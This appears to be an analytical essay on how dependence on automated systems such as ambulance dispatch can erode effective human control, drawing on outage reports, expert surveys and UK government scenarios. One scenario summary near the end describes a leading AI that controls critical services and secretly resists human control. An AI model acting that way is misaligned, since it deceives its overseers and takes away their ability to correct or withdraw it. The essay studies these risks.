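# Dependence on automated infrastructure and the loss of human control: scenarios compared with formal analyses of lock-in

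## How dependence on automation could cost people control

A society depends on automated infrastructure when it relies on machines for a service, such as electricity, telephone calls or ambulance dispatch, that people could not quickly provide at an acceptable level without them. Engineers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether this dependence can grow until a society can no longer change or withdraw the machines, even if doing so is legal and the machines do not resist.

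A hypothetical hospital region runs its ambulances through an automated dispatch system that ranks each call by urgency and picks a crew. The region's board owns the system and has the legal authority and technical means to switch it off. But the last dispatchers who could do the job with cards, a map and a radio retired some years ago, and the region has trained nobody since. If the board comes to dislike how the software ranks patients, it can turn the software off immediately, but most ambulances will then stop arriving.

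The board has formal control, meaning the legal right and the physical means to change or stop the system. It lacks effective control, meaning the ability to do so without consequences that those in charge could not bear. A neighbouring region with the same software and contract has both kinds of control because it also has forty practised dispatchers on its rota. An inspector who read only the contracts would miss this difference.

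Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and attributed the gap between them to information. In their model, a superior who has studied the options picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If she has not, she does best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. Let E be the chance that she is informed, e the chance that he is, and α the fraction of B that his favourite project brings her on average. Her expected return, leaving aside the effort of studying the options, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, she approves his proposal 72% of the time, although she always has the right to overrule him. Her expected return is then about 85% of B if their aims nearly match (α = 0.9), but about 42% if they diverge (α = 0.3).

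That model concerns people in firms, and it covers only part of the board's problem. Even a perfectly informed board would have no dispatchers to take over from the system. People in charge can lose effective control because they know too little to give sensible orders, or because they have nothing to replace the system with.

### The argument in four steps

The route from an ordinary purchase to lost control runs like this:

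1. People adopt a system because it works better than what they had.
2. The fallback (any other way of supplying the service, including equipment, staff, skills and written procedures) decays, or someone removes it.
3. Withdrawal becomes too costly.
4. Those in charge can no longer change what the system does.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require any account of catastrophe to give separate evidence for each step, because support for one step does not carry over to the others.

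Adoption is usually the easiest step to show. Showing it requires comparing the service with and without the system under the same load, and finding some sign that people chose the system for its performance. A region that bought its software because a ministry was paying adopted it for a different reason, and may find it easier to stop using it.

It is harder to establish whether the fallback has decayed, because a written procedure is weak evidence that it still works. South East Coast Ambulance Service's 23-page *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023) makes paper the default when the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software goes down, whether or not the outage is planned. A timed exercise with real call volumes would be needed to show whether such a procedure would work in practice.

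London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes how the dispatch software slowed until it was unusable shortly after midnight, on the busiest night of the year. Staff had regular training on the paper backup, a card index that follows the same triage system as the software but is much slower to use. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and six, but on New Year's Day it regularly takes more than 2,500. Staff using the cards could not keep up, and other agencies had to answer 494 of the calls. Reviewers found that one patient who died had potentially waited longer for treatment because of the outage and the volume of calls, and they left the coroner to determine the effect of any delay.

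In April the service deliberately switched back to paper overnight, when fewer people call. It stayed on paper until 13:30 the next day with no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. The same backup had been inadequate in January, so saying that a fallback "remains" means little without specifying the load it has to carry.

Neither night shows decay, which happens over years. Measuring it would require staffing figures, training hours and repeated exercise results. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that organisations often expect human ability to return once they remove an AI system, but then lack skilled staff and the tacit knowledge those staff carried. The argument relies on older research into deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. It is plausible, but it doesn't establish how fast operators in a particular control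 room would lose their skills.

For the third step, someone has to produce a price, a timetable and a budget. The phrase "too costly" has no clear meaning until we know who would pay.

The argument most often has a gap at its fourth step, where it infers that people have lost control of a system because it would be too hard to withdraw. No city can do without its water mains, yet cities still control how they are run by setting standards, ordering repairs and fining the company. A region that cannot withdraw its dispatch software may likewise be able to have the ranking rules rewritten. For the region to lose control, something else has to go wrong. The supplier might refuse the change, knowing that the region cannot carry out its threat to leave, or nobody in the region might understand the rules well enough to say what should replace them. The best evidence would be a documented case in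 which those in charge wanted a change, ordered it and had to give up. A lack of such attempts does not show whether the region has control, since a board might leave the software running because it is satisfied or because it has no choice.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the captive case, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested changeover plans all make intervention easier.

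### Lock-in, fragility, irreversibility and loss of control

Scenarios of dependence tend to run four conditions together, and each of them can occur without the other three.

Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even if another would have served better. It often comes from increasing returns, where each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next. A hospital, for example, might keep a clumsy payroll program because replacing it would cost more than the program wastes. The hospital has no worse problem than lock-in if the program seldom fails, clerks could pay everyone by hand for a month, the previous program would still run, and the finance director can have the current one changed or stopped on any working day.

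Fragility is the tendency of a system to suffer disproportionate losses from a disturbance. It can result from cascading failure, in which the loss of some parts causes the loss of others that depend on them. A clinic that keeps its appointments on a single rented server loses a day's work when the connection drops. The clinic still has control, though, because it can restore the list by evening, change supplier next month for almost nothing, and shut the system down whenever it wants.

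A change is irreversible if there is no way back to the earlier state within a stated time and budget. A hospital that scans its paper records and pulps the originals can never get them back, but it can still move the scans cheaply between suppliers, keep copies on three sites and decide who reads them. The stated time matters because a region without dispatchers cannot replace them in a week, but might do so with two years of training. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a long period without recovery does not prove recovery impossible. Anyone who claims irreversibility has to explain what removed the alternatives.

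Loss of control here means losing effective control, but official definitions differ on whether the loss has to last. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the International AI Safety Report, systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If a drone carrying blood samples loses its radio link for ten minutes, nobody can steer it or call it back. Its operators have lost control under the European definition, if that is stretched to cover drones, but not under the report's, because the link will return. Couriers could carry the samples in the meantime, and another make of drone would cost little more, so the operators face no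 lock-in and not much fragility.

The second definition includes a kind of irreversibility in loss of control, so the two cannot be studied separately. The first is more useful for infrastructure. Barrett and colleagues also report a distinction between active loss of control, where an AI system works against its overseers, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Dependence is mainly a form of passive loss and usually builds up slowly.

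### When staying is rational and still regretted

Lock-in lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose that a dispatch system does harm worth 5 a year (in millions of pounds, say) compared with the best alternative, and will go on doing so indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5%, a pound next year counts for 1/1.05 of a pound today, a pound the year after for 1/1.05², and so on. The present value of the harm is the sum of the series:

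5/1.05 + 5/1.05² + 5/1.05³ + … = 5/0.05 = 100

The switching cost is everything the region must spend or give up to move from one system to the other, including new software, retraining, and worse service during the changeover. If that cost is 120, it exceeds the harm of 100 that the region would avoid by leaving, so the region does better to stay. It may still regret its position, because it could have avoided the whole 100 by buying the alternative at the outset, when the price was similar and there was nothing to undo.

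Modest changes reverse the choice:

| What changes | Present value of harm | Switching cost | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| Switching cost falls to 90 | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| Harm rises to 7 a year | 140 | 120 | +20 |
| Discount rate falls to 4% | 125 | 120 | +5 |

Switching breaks even at a switching cost of 100 or a yearly harm of 6. A shared data format, or a neighbour willing to lend dispatchers for six months, might be enough to reach break-even, so lock-in need not be permanent.

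Lock-in can also tighten over time as people lose the manual skills they would need to fall back on. If leaving would cost 80 in the year of adoption, and each year without manual training adds 5, the switching cost reaches 100 after four years and there is no longer a case for leaving.

A region that would benefit from leaving an automated system may still be sensible to wait, and to an outside observer it would look the same as a region that is locked in. Suppose leaving brings a benefit of 100, and the switching cost is 90 today and 80 next year. Leaving now gains 10, while leaving in a year gains 20, which is worth about 19 today.

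The comparison of harm with switching cost leaves out whether the region can afford to switch and who bears the harm. With reserves of 200 and a switching cost of 120, the region is locked in but keeps full effective control. It stays because staying is cheaper, and it could switch immediately if the harm rose sharply. With reserves of 50, no credit and a switching cost of 90, it has good reason to switch but cannot afford to. If patients bear 4 of the 5 in yearly harm and the board counts only its own share, the board puts the present value of the harm at 20 and will not pay even the lower switching cost of 90.

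### Scenarios, forecasts and formal models

A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future, written to test plans or provoke discussion. It implies no probability unless its writers state one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which many small decisions to delegate erode people's skills and judgment until reversal is practically impossible. A forecast gives a probability for an event that others can check, such as a 10% chance that by the end of 2030 a named region will be unable to dispatch by hand within a day of an outage. A formal model derives consequences from stated assumptions, as the switching-cost sum does.

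*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how delegating to AI affects human ability. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of sustained practice without AI to recover. This figure is theoretical, since nobody has yet measured the rates of loss and recovery it depends on. The paper also makes testable predictions, including that ability drops abruptly once AI performance passes a threshold.

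Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less likely. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 41% chance of happening. If each step had a 50% chance, the sequence would have about a 6% chance.

The idea began in fiction. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), a global Machine feeds, clothes and houses everyone. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, no one understands the Machine as a whole, and at the end its repair system itself needs repair. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide technical readership in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He reprinted a passage in which people drift into such reliance on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose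 bombs had killed three people, wrote the passage. Joy condemned the crimes but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. People in the passage lose control both because they depend too heavily on the machines to switch them off and because they can't follow the decisions that keep the system running.

### Five questions to ask of any case

By the morning of 17 November 2026, officials in the US state of Vermont had taken Valcour, a dispatch and records system, offline because its vendor had warned of a possible security threat.

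1. What do people depend on? Valcour handles dispatch and records for nearly all of Vermont's law enforcement and supports many fire and ambulance services, according to Police1's *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident*. The 911 emergency line kept working, as Flavin (2026), in *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline*, reported.
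2. What fallback remains? Police went back to older systems, and some to pen and paper. The state police said that every agency should have a backup, but that the backups would differ.
3. What does withdrawal cost, and how long does it take? A police chief told Solsaa (2026), in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*, that officers arrived as quickly as before but knew less about the people they would meet, which could put them in more danger. The state hoped to have an interim digital system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January.
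4. Who can decide it? State officials could, and they acted within hours of the warning.
5. What would restore the earlier state? Officials were considering a return to the system that Valcour had replaced, which is possible only if that system still runs and people can still work it.

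## The 2006 expert survey on dependencies that could not be reversed

In the winter of 2005–06 the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, and Elon University in North Carolina asked 742 people who worked on the internet or followed it closely whether a version of this argument would come true by 2020. In *The Future of the Internet II*, Anderson and Rainie (2006) reported that 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer.

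The scenario concerned "intelligent agents", programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, and "distributed control", in which many linked machines jointly run a process. By 2020 these would cut people out of some key activities, such as surveillance, security and tracking, so completely that technology outside human control would lead to dangers and to "dependencies that will not be recognized until it is impossible to reverse them". Society would be on a "J-curve" of accelerating change. Hospitals, power grids and telephones came up only in the respondents' answers.

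Anderson and Rainie drew on industry reports and public predictions for their scenarios, which they wrote to provoke discussion. Neither Pew nor Elon forecast that this scenario would happen.

### Who answered, and what they voted on

For an earlier survey in 2003, the researchers invited about 200 early internet experts, whom they had found by searching documents from 1990 to 1995, and encouraged them to bring in others. For the 2006 survey, they went back to the 304 people who had taken part, asked them to invite colleagues, and wrote to active members of bodies such as the Internet Society, the World Wide Web Consortium and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. Other respondents came from Pew's own mailing list. More than half of the final group had been online before 1993, and roughly a quarter lived and worked outside North America. The sample was not random, so the results have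 no calculable margin of error and the percentages describe only the people who answered.

About 312 people agreed and about 401 disagreed, but each gave a single answer to several claims at once. The web edition of Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* has a chapter of signed explanations. Glenn Ricart, a member of the Internet Society's board, expected nearly complete automation of surveillance, security and tracking, with unintended consequences that might kill people. But he rejected the idea that these would be impossible to reverse. An unsigned respondent in Elon University's *The 2006 Survey* likewise disagreed "only" with the part about reversal.

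Respondents could therefore vote against the scenario whether they expected none of it or most of it. Anderson and Rainie acknowledged that many respondents qualified their answers in this way. They still summarised the result by saying that most respondents thought humans would remain in charge of technology until 2020, which is a stronger claim than the votes support.

Responses also seem to have varied by occupation. According to Pew Research Center, those who disagreed included many engineers and computer scientists, many of whom objected to the phrase "impossible to reverse". Many sociologists, government workers and network policymakers thought parts of the scenario deserved serious discussion.

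### The power plug

Fred Baker, then chairman of the Internet Society's board, answered that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from unplugging it. He was right about formal control. An owner who can reach a machine's power cable can stop it, and even a network spread over many sites has owners who can switch it off.

Effective control over a system depends on what happens after it is switched off. London's ambulance service could manage on paper on an April night in 2017 but not on New Year's Day, when more people were calling for an ambulance. Its engineers could have switched the system off just as easily on either night.

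Baker's argument is more persuasive for systems that people can switch off in part, for an hour or in one district. But switching a system off doesn't change how it works. A board that wants its software to rank patients differently, for example, needs someone who can rewrite the rules.

Pekka Nikander, of Ericsson Research and the Internet Architecture Board, based his argument on human control of armed force rather than on the ability to switch systems off. As long as people control armed force, he wrote, no technical change is irreversible, although the reversal might take the form of a socioeconomic collapse. This is a large concession. If irreversibility means having no way back within a stated time and budget, a society that could go back only by collapsing is already in an irreversible position, because nobody would set a budget that large. Nikander does show that "impossible" was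 too strong a word, since people in such a society would still have formal control even though they had lost effective control.

Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, thought that people always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was an airline agent who tells a passenger that the computer won't allow something. Somebody at the airline decided to limit what agents could override, and that decision could presumably be changed. The agent has neither formal nor effective control, while the managers have formal control and probably effective control. Estabrook added that she could equally have agreed with the scenario, since people did seem willing to hand control to systems.

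A choice like that is easy to undo only while the fallback still exists. The airline can restore an override by changing its software, but that will not bring back manual rebooking if the airline has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it.

### Why people might notice too late

Robert Shaw, an adviser at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gave a reason to expect that people would recognize these dependencies late. He wrote that even the primitive networks of 2006 were poorly understood, including how one failure could multiply into others, and that the science of such dependencies was growing more slowly than the desire to install the technology. For instance, a hospital might plan to telephone for help if its computer network fails, without knowing that its telephones run over the same network.

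Howard Rheingold, who writes about technology and society, thought the power grid was already too complex for anyone to control predictably at all times, and took its periodic large failures as evidence. These failures are good evidence that the grid is fragile, but they give little support to the claim that dependence could not be reversed, because blackouts, like the Iberian one of 2025, end when engineers restore the supply.

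Gwynne Kostin, who directed web communications at the US Department of Homeland Security, thought that non-technical backups would become more important even as people kept forgetting about them. She recalled that during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, someone suggested a data standard for emergency deployments when the affected areas had no electricity or internet access, their batteries were running down, and water had swamped their equipment.

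Other respondents expected people to push back before matters went so far. Sean Mead, an internet consultant, compared the process to an immune response, in which initial damage leads people to install lasting safeguards. This requires early damage that people can see and survive, but the slow loss of a skill may do no visible damage until someone needs the skill.

An anonymous respondent in Elon University's collection expected suppliers to compete by offering systems that customers could control. That hope is reasonable where customers can still change suppliers, but less so if switching costs are high.

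Another anonymous respondent argued that any irreversible dependency must sustain life, and that people would probably not see it as a problem. But people who cannot live without their water mains may still want them run differently, and their dependence is a problem if it prevents that.

### Judging the scenario in 2020 and 2026

Apart from the J-curve, the scenario contains four claims: automation would remove human input, it would create dependence, people would recognise this too late, and they would be unable to reverse it.

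On a loose reading, the claim about human input was true before the survey. Pew Research Center noted that distributed control systems had long handled power grids, traffic signals, refineries and water management, with people intervening remotely. By 2020 banks' software was refusing card payments without a person reviewing each one. On a strict reading, which requires that people have no part in the activity, the claim was false for surveillance and security in 2020 and is still false in 2026. Software makes many of the individual decisions, but people set the rules, follow up alerts and decide whom to watch.

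Automation had created dependence by 2020, as London's New Year's Day outage showed, and still creates it in 2026, as Vermont's police found when they lost their records system. These cases were noticed because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how common such dependence is.

Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University offered telephone operators as a counterexample, because automating their work "hasn't led to 'dangers and dependencies'". But it did lead to dependence, since no telephone company could connect today's calls by hand. That hardly anyone minds suggests only that dependence can be harmless. Even Anthony Rutkowski of VeriSign, one of the most dismissive respondents, called autonomous technology "indispensable" in 2006.

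The claim that people would recognise their dependence too late is much harder to score, partly because the scenario does not specify which people. One anonymous respondent expected the larger public to notice the trends only when they were very difficult to rein in, although others would notice earlier. Kerry Kelley, of the internet company Snapnames.com, thought the fact that the survey asked the question suggested the scenario would not happen. The question does show that some people recognised the general danger in 2006, but they could still have missed specific cases of it. A hospital manager, for example, can know that dependence is a danger without knowing which of the hospital's backups has stopped working.

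Any list of society's dependencies made in 2020 would also have a selection problem, because it could include only those that somebody had already recognised. The dependencies that would best support the claim would be missing, and might be discovered years later or never. A short list could mean that few dependencies existed or that few people had looked.

The question is easier to answer for a single system. An investigator could compare the date when those in charge lost their fallback with the date when they learned it was gone. Suppose an ambulance service's last dispatcher trained to work by hand retired in 2021, and its board discovers in a 2026 exercise that nobody can dispatch that way. The board learned this five years late. Whether that is too late depends on whether it can still train new dispatchers, so the investigator first has to determine whether the loss can be reversed.

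"Impossible to reverse" is hard to score because the scenario doesn't specify a deadline, a budget or the state to which people would return. Jim Archuleta, a manager at the network equipment company Ciena, expected reversal to be "difficult and nearly impossible" in some cases, but without a budget nobody can distinguish a difficult reversal from an impossible one.

Vermont's experience shows the problem with not specifying what a reversal would return to. Taking Valcour offline showed that the state could stop using one supplier's product, but not that the police could give up digital records for good, which nobody tried.

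It is also easier to show that a dependence can be reversed than that it cannot. A successful return would show that people could reverse their dependence on that system, but a failed attempt might only have been a bad attempt, and if nobody tries, there is no evidence either way. Because the scenario required only some dependencies to be irreversible, a few successful returns would not refute it. The claims about late recognition and reversal were therefore unproven in 2020 and remain so in 2026.

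### The review of 2020

In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) looked back at four rounds of expert predictions about 2020, made between 2005 and 2011. They examined eight predictions, on subjects such as human intelligence, social tolerance, virtual reality and mobile connections. They mentioned that the 2005–06 round had asked whether humans could control the development of technology, but did not include that question among the eight. Two of the three researchers had written the original report, so they would have been well placed to judge the answers to that question.

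Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, expressed a similar idea in one of their interviews. He used the historian Thomas Hughes's term "technological momentum" to describe how turning back becomes very difficult, if not impossible, once a technological system is deeply embedded in a society's norms and processes. Carr believed that the internet had reached this stage, but he thought people could still make some beneficial changes and suggested starting with the role of computers in education. Unlike the 2006 wording, his view allowed for a society that can adjust a technology but cannot abandon it. He gave no time limit or price for turning back either, so his judgment is no easier to check.

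### Later surveys and the missing trend

Elon and Pew canvassed opinion again in 2023 on a related subject, human agency, which is broader than dependence on infrastructure. For example, a woman whose bank refuses her a loan because of an automated score has lost some say over her own life, even if the bank could stop using the score tomorrow.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. One relevant risk, "loss of human agency", covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The other, "overreliance and unsafe use", includes emotional or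 material dependence on AI, and harm from using it inappropriately in critical situations such as a medical emergency.

The question was very different from the one in 2006. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts estimated how likely a given risk was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. They divided 100 points among the levels, which ranged from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

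Experts also rated a second case, in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In this case, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. Loss of human agency was not one of the five, so its average was between about 5% and 10%.

That figure is high for a five-year period, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people with a record of accurate forecasting often give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes. Participants also rated severity only in fields where they considered themselves knowledgeable, and 127 of the 272 did so for loss of human agency.

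Another difficulty is that the scale measures harm, and people can lose effective control without suffering much harm. If a region's dispatch software worked well but nobody there could change or replace it, an expert would find no deaths, damage or financial losses to record. The scale does include civil rights and democratic norms, so it might capture the same problem at a national level. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may find the scale's thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change.

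The ratings for overreliance may reflect the same difficulty. Overreliance ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may not have fully captured the experts' concerns, or that some risks outside their own fields seemed especially vivid.

It would be a mistake to set the 42% of 2006 beside the 5–10% of 2026 and conclude that experts have become calmer. The first figure is a share of people and the second is an average of probabilities. Suppose that respondents in 2006 agreed whenever they thought the scenario more likely than not. Leaving out those who gave no answer, about 44% agreed and 56% disagreed. The average probability behind that vote could have been anywhere between these extremes:

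- If those who agreed put the chance at barely 50% and everyone else put it at zero, the average was 0.44 × 50% = 22%.
- If those who agreed were certain and everyone else was just short of 50%, the average was 0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 50% = 72%.

Arent Greve, of the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration, was unusual in giving a number. He guessed there was about a 30% chance that such systems would develop, and thought some might be reversible and others not.

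Even if both surveys had collected probabilities, those probabilities would have been for different outcomes. Respondents in 2006 considered irreversible dependence on automation about 14 years ahead, while those in 2025 considered measurable harm from AI five years ahead. The 2006 respondents were largely internet specialists, and the 2025 respondents were largely specialists in AI risk. To find a trend, researchers would have to ask comparable groups the same question several times, specifying the system, the deadline and the budget for reversing dependence on it.

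## British government scenarios for 2055 and 2030

The British government's scenario teams write several contrasting futures, rather than the single future that Pew and Elon asked experts to accept or reject. Officials then check how a policy would fare in each one. One set of scenarios, from 2006, is set in 2055 and deals mainly with transport. Two others, from 2023 and 2026, concern artificial intelligence in 2030.

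### How to build a set of scenarios

Suppose that a health department is thinking of automating ambulance dispatch across the country.

1. Officials and outside experts list the drivers of change, meaning anything that could shape the outcome, such as an ageing population, cyberattacks or the retirement of experienced dispatchers.
2. They choose the critical uncertainties, which are the drivers that matter most and are hardest to predict. The population will almost certainly age, so that becomes a background assumption. Nobody knows whether the software supplier will still serve the country in ten years, or whether the public will trust the system.
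3. They give each uncertainty two extreme outcomes and combine them. Two uncertainties produce four futures.
4. They write a narrative for each future, describing how the country got there and what life is like.
5. They take a policy, such as closing the manual control rooms, and ask in which futures it would fail.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office, which advises ministers, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, gave 32 possible combinations. Staff then used morphological analysis, which meant comparing every pair of outcomes to find those that could not plausibly occur together. That left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

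If staff decide at this stage that two outcomes can't occur together, they discard 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still vary. One mistaken judgement could therefore exclude a quarter of the possibilities. Because the experts voted for variety, the number of scenarios in which a theme appears doesn't indicate how likely it is.

### Four transport futures for 2055

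*Intelligent Infrastructure Futures* (Curry, Hodgson and colleagues, 2006), written for the government programme Foresight, presents four scenarios for how Britain might adopt "intelligent" infrastructure, which uses sensors and software to collect information and respond to it. The project defined infrastructure to include telecommunications, water and energy, but most of the work was about moving people and goods. The Office of Science and Technology's *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures Project Overview* asks, for example, whether drivers would let a central system control their cars if that ended congestion. Nearly 300 people took part in the project.

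Workshop participants identified 60 drivers of change and chose two uncertainties: whether people accept intelligent infrastructure, and how much damage transport does to the environment.

| | Low-impact transport | High-impact transport |
|---|---|---|
| People accept intelligent infrastructure | Perpetual Motion | Good Intentions |
| People resist it | Urban Colonies | Tribal Trading |

In the Perpetual Motion scenario, clean energy lets people keep travelling and consuming. Almost everyone carries an encrypted identity device that manages money, plans journeys and alerts parents when a child leaves school. By 2040 nobody can play a full part in society without one, and it is the only way to reserve a seat on the fast trains to Europe. Curry and colleagues rate this society's systems as highly robust because they follow common standards.

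People in Perpetual Motion can opt out for a while. A tired commuter called Jill switches off her car's systems and takes a longer way home with an old paper map, planning to claim a system failure if anyone tries to fine her. Mike, who runs a delivery business, leaves the software to manage it and goes to the pub, accepting that he will make 20% less money that afternoon. That 20% measures what Mike adds to the software. The scenario doesn't give what he would earn without the software, which would be more useful for a study of dependence.

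Good Intentions also has widespread automation, but the government uses it to ration carbon. A pilot traffic-management system gridlocks Birmingham more than once, and the government postpones the national roll-out before going ahead. By 2055 people need a smart card with carbon credits to drive, eat out or take a shower. Some drivers hack the controls, and rich people buy extra credits. Ordinary people find it hard to opt out because the law forbids it, although they can still cycle or take the bus. The government could presumably lift the rationing, so the scenario describes compulsion more than a loss of human control.

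In the Urban Colonies scenario, people distrust large networks after a computer virus, repeated crashes and breaches of privacy. They use plenty of intelligent technology but keep the systems separate, so a failure in one is less likely to spread. A trial of driverless vehicles stops after one hits a pedestrian, and human drivers return. This reversal is easy because there are still drivers to bring back during the trial. Keeping systems separate makes daily life less convenient, as long-distance travel is unreliable and companies struggle to coordinate deliveries.

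In Tribal Trading, people lose automation without choosing to. An energy shock makes power cuts routine, the banks collapse, and the last computer chip factory closes in about 2025. People scavenge chips from cars and toys, and link simple terminals by low-power radio. Towns where people still have mechanical skills cope better than those that relied on the knowledge economy. Curry and colleagues put Britain's population at 42 million in 2043, compared with about 60 million when they were writing. Society has stabilised by 2055, two generations after the shock, but people are poorer, colder and hungrier. The fallback keeps some services going, but far below an acceptable level and amid severe hardship.

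Some people who tested the scenarios found this one implausible because they expected the government to seize energy supplies by force or rush to build nuclear power stations before society broke down. Curry and colleagues replied that such measures would add to the instability, and that nuclear stations take too long to build. They answered those who thought politicians would act before the crisis began by pointing out that World3, a computer model of population, industry and resources, most often produces overshoot and collapse. The point about building times is stronger than the one about World3, because how often a model produces a result depends partly on which runs its users choose to make.

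Curry and colleagues also drew a cause-and-effect diagram for each scenario. The one for Perpetual Motion includes people's "degree of dependence on the system" as a variable. Some loops draw people further into a hyperactive life, while in others stress makes them pull back after a delay. The diagram gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it doesn't show whether dependence would grow or shrink overall. If the first kind of loop added 10% a year to dependence and the second removed 4%, dependence would double in about 12 years. If the figures were reversed, it would shrink.

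### Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge

The Government Office for Science prepared its first AI scenarios quickly, to inform the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) scores each of the five scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI "Wild West" and AI Disappoints, the problems come mainly from accidents, misuse or slow progress. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, they come from automation controlled by a few technology companies.

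Of the five scenarios, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge comes closest to describing dependence. In it, highly capable general systems are rapidly becoming embedded in the economy and in people's lives, and one may be too capable for anyone to evaluate across all its applications. The scenario scores 5 for capability, 1 for access, 4 for safety, 5 for use and 2 for cooperation. None of the other four scores above 3 for use.

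Hospital staff can test dispatch software against last year's calls. A general system that also writes discharge letters, orders blood and plans rotas needs a test for each job, and further tests for jobs that affect one another. Fifty jobs make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, not counting groups of three. The safety score of 4 is less reassuring than it looks, because people can only judge the system on the uses they have tested.

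Managers who can't evaluate a system may lose effective control of it just because they lack information. The scenario's two-sentence summary raises that possibility but doesn't mention fallbacks, costs or who could withdraw the system.

The last of these omissions is partly deliberate. The Government Office for Science wrote all five futures without any new British policies, so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also left out any future that was largely benign. The government would be an obvious candidate to order the withdrawal of a dangerous system, but it never tries to in these scenarios, so they aren't evidence that it would fail.

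### The 2026 replacement

By June 2026 the office thought its first set of scenarios needed updating. The longest software tasks that leading models could finish about half the time had grown from minutes to around 12 hours. ChatGPT's weekly users had risen from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and spending by the largest technology firms had more than doubled in two years. Chinese companies led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

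The new set has six critical uncertainties, because peer reviewers wanted the effect of AI on jobs kept apart from how widely people use it. Each scenario again has scores from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
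| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and organisations give AI limited autonomy. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but cheap open-weight systems spread widely, and criminals and runaway programs cause serious damage. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote office work but mainly helps workers, while in Transformation Economy, where it can also do most of this work, it replaces many of them. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system, which controls critical services, secretly resists human control.

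A score of 1 for capability still means systems much better than those of 2026, and a score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

### Health, power and communications

The 2006 scenarios mention health only briefly. In Perpetual Motion, software can arrange a remote appointment with a doctor. In Tribal Trading, treatment is more likely to go to people who can pay and have better long-term prospects. The 2023 scenarios include the hope of medical breakthroughs.

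In the 2026 narratives, public opposition keeps AI out of some healthcare in Slow Burn, and cultural expectations do the same in Open Frontier. Patients in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy get better diagnosis, treatment and personal care plans. But many workers in Augmented Growth depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails, and their skills are deteriorating, a particular concern in high-stakes industries. Augmented Growth also has the highest possible score for security, so a system can be well behaved and well protected while the people who use it lose the ability to do without it.

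Transformation Economy includes another way to lose a fallback. In many sectors, employers almost stop recruiting beginners but keep experienced staff, and shortages appear as they leave. If a hospital stopped training radiologists in 2028, an inspector in 2030 would still find plenty of experienced ones who could read scans unaided, and might conclude that the fallback was sound even though nobody was learning to replace them.

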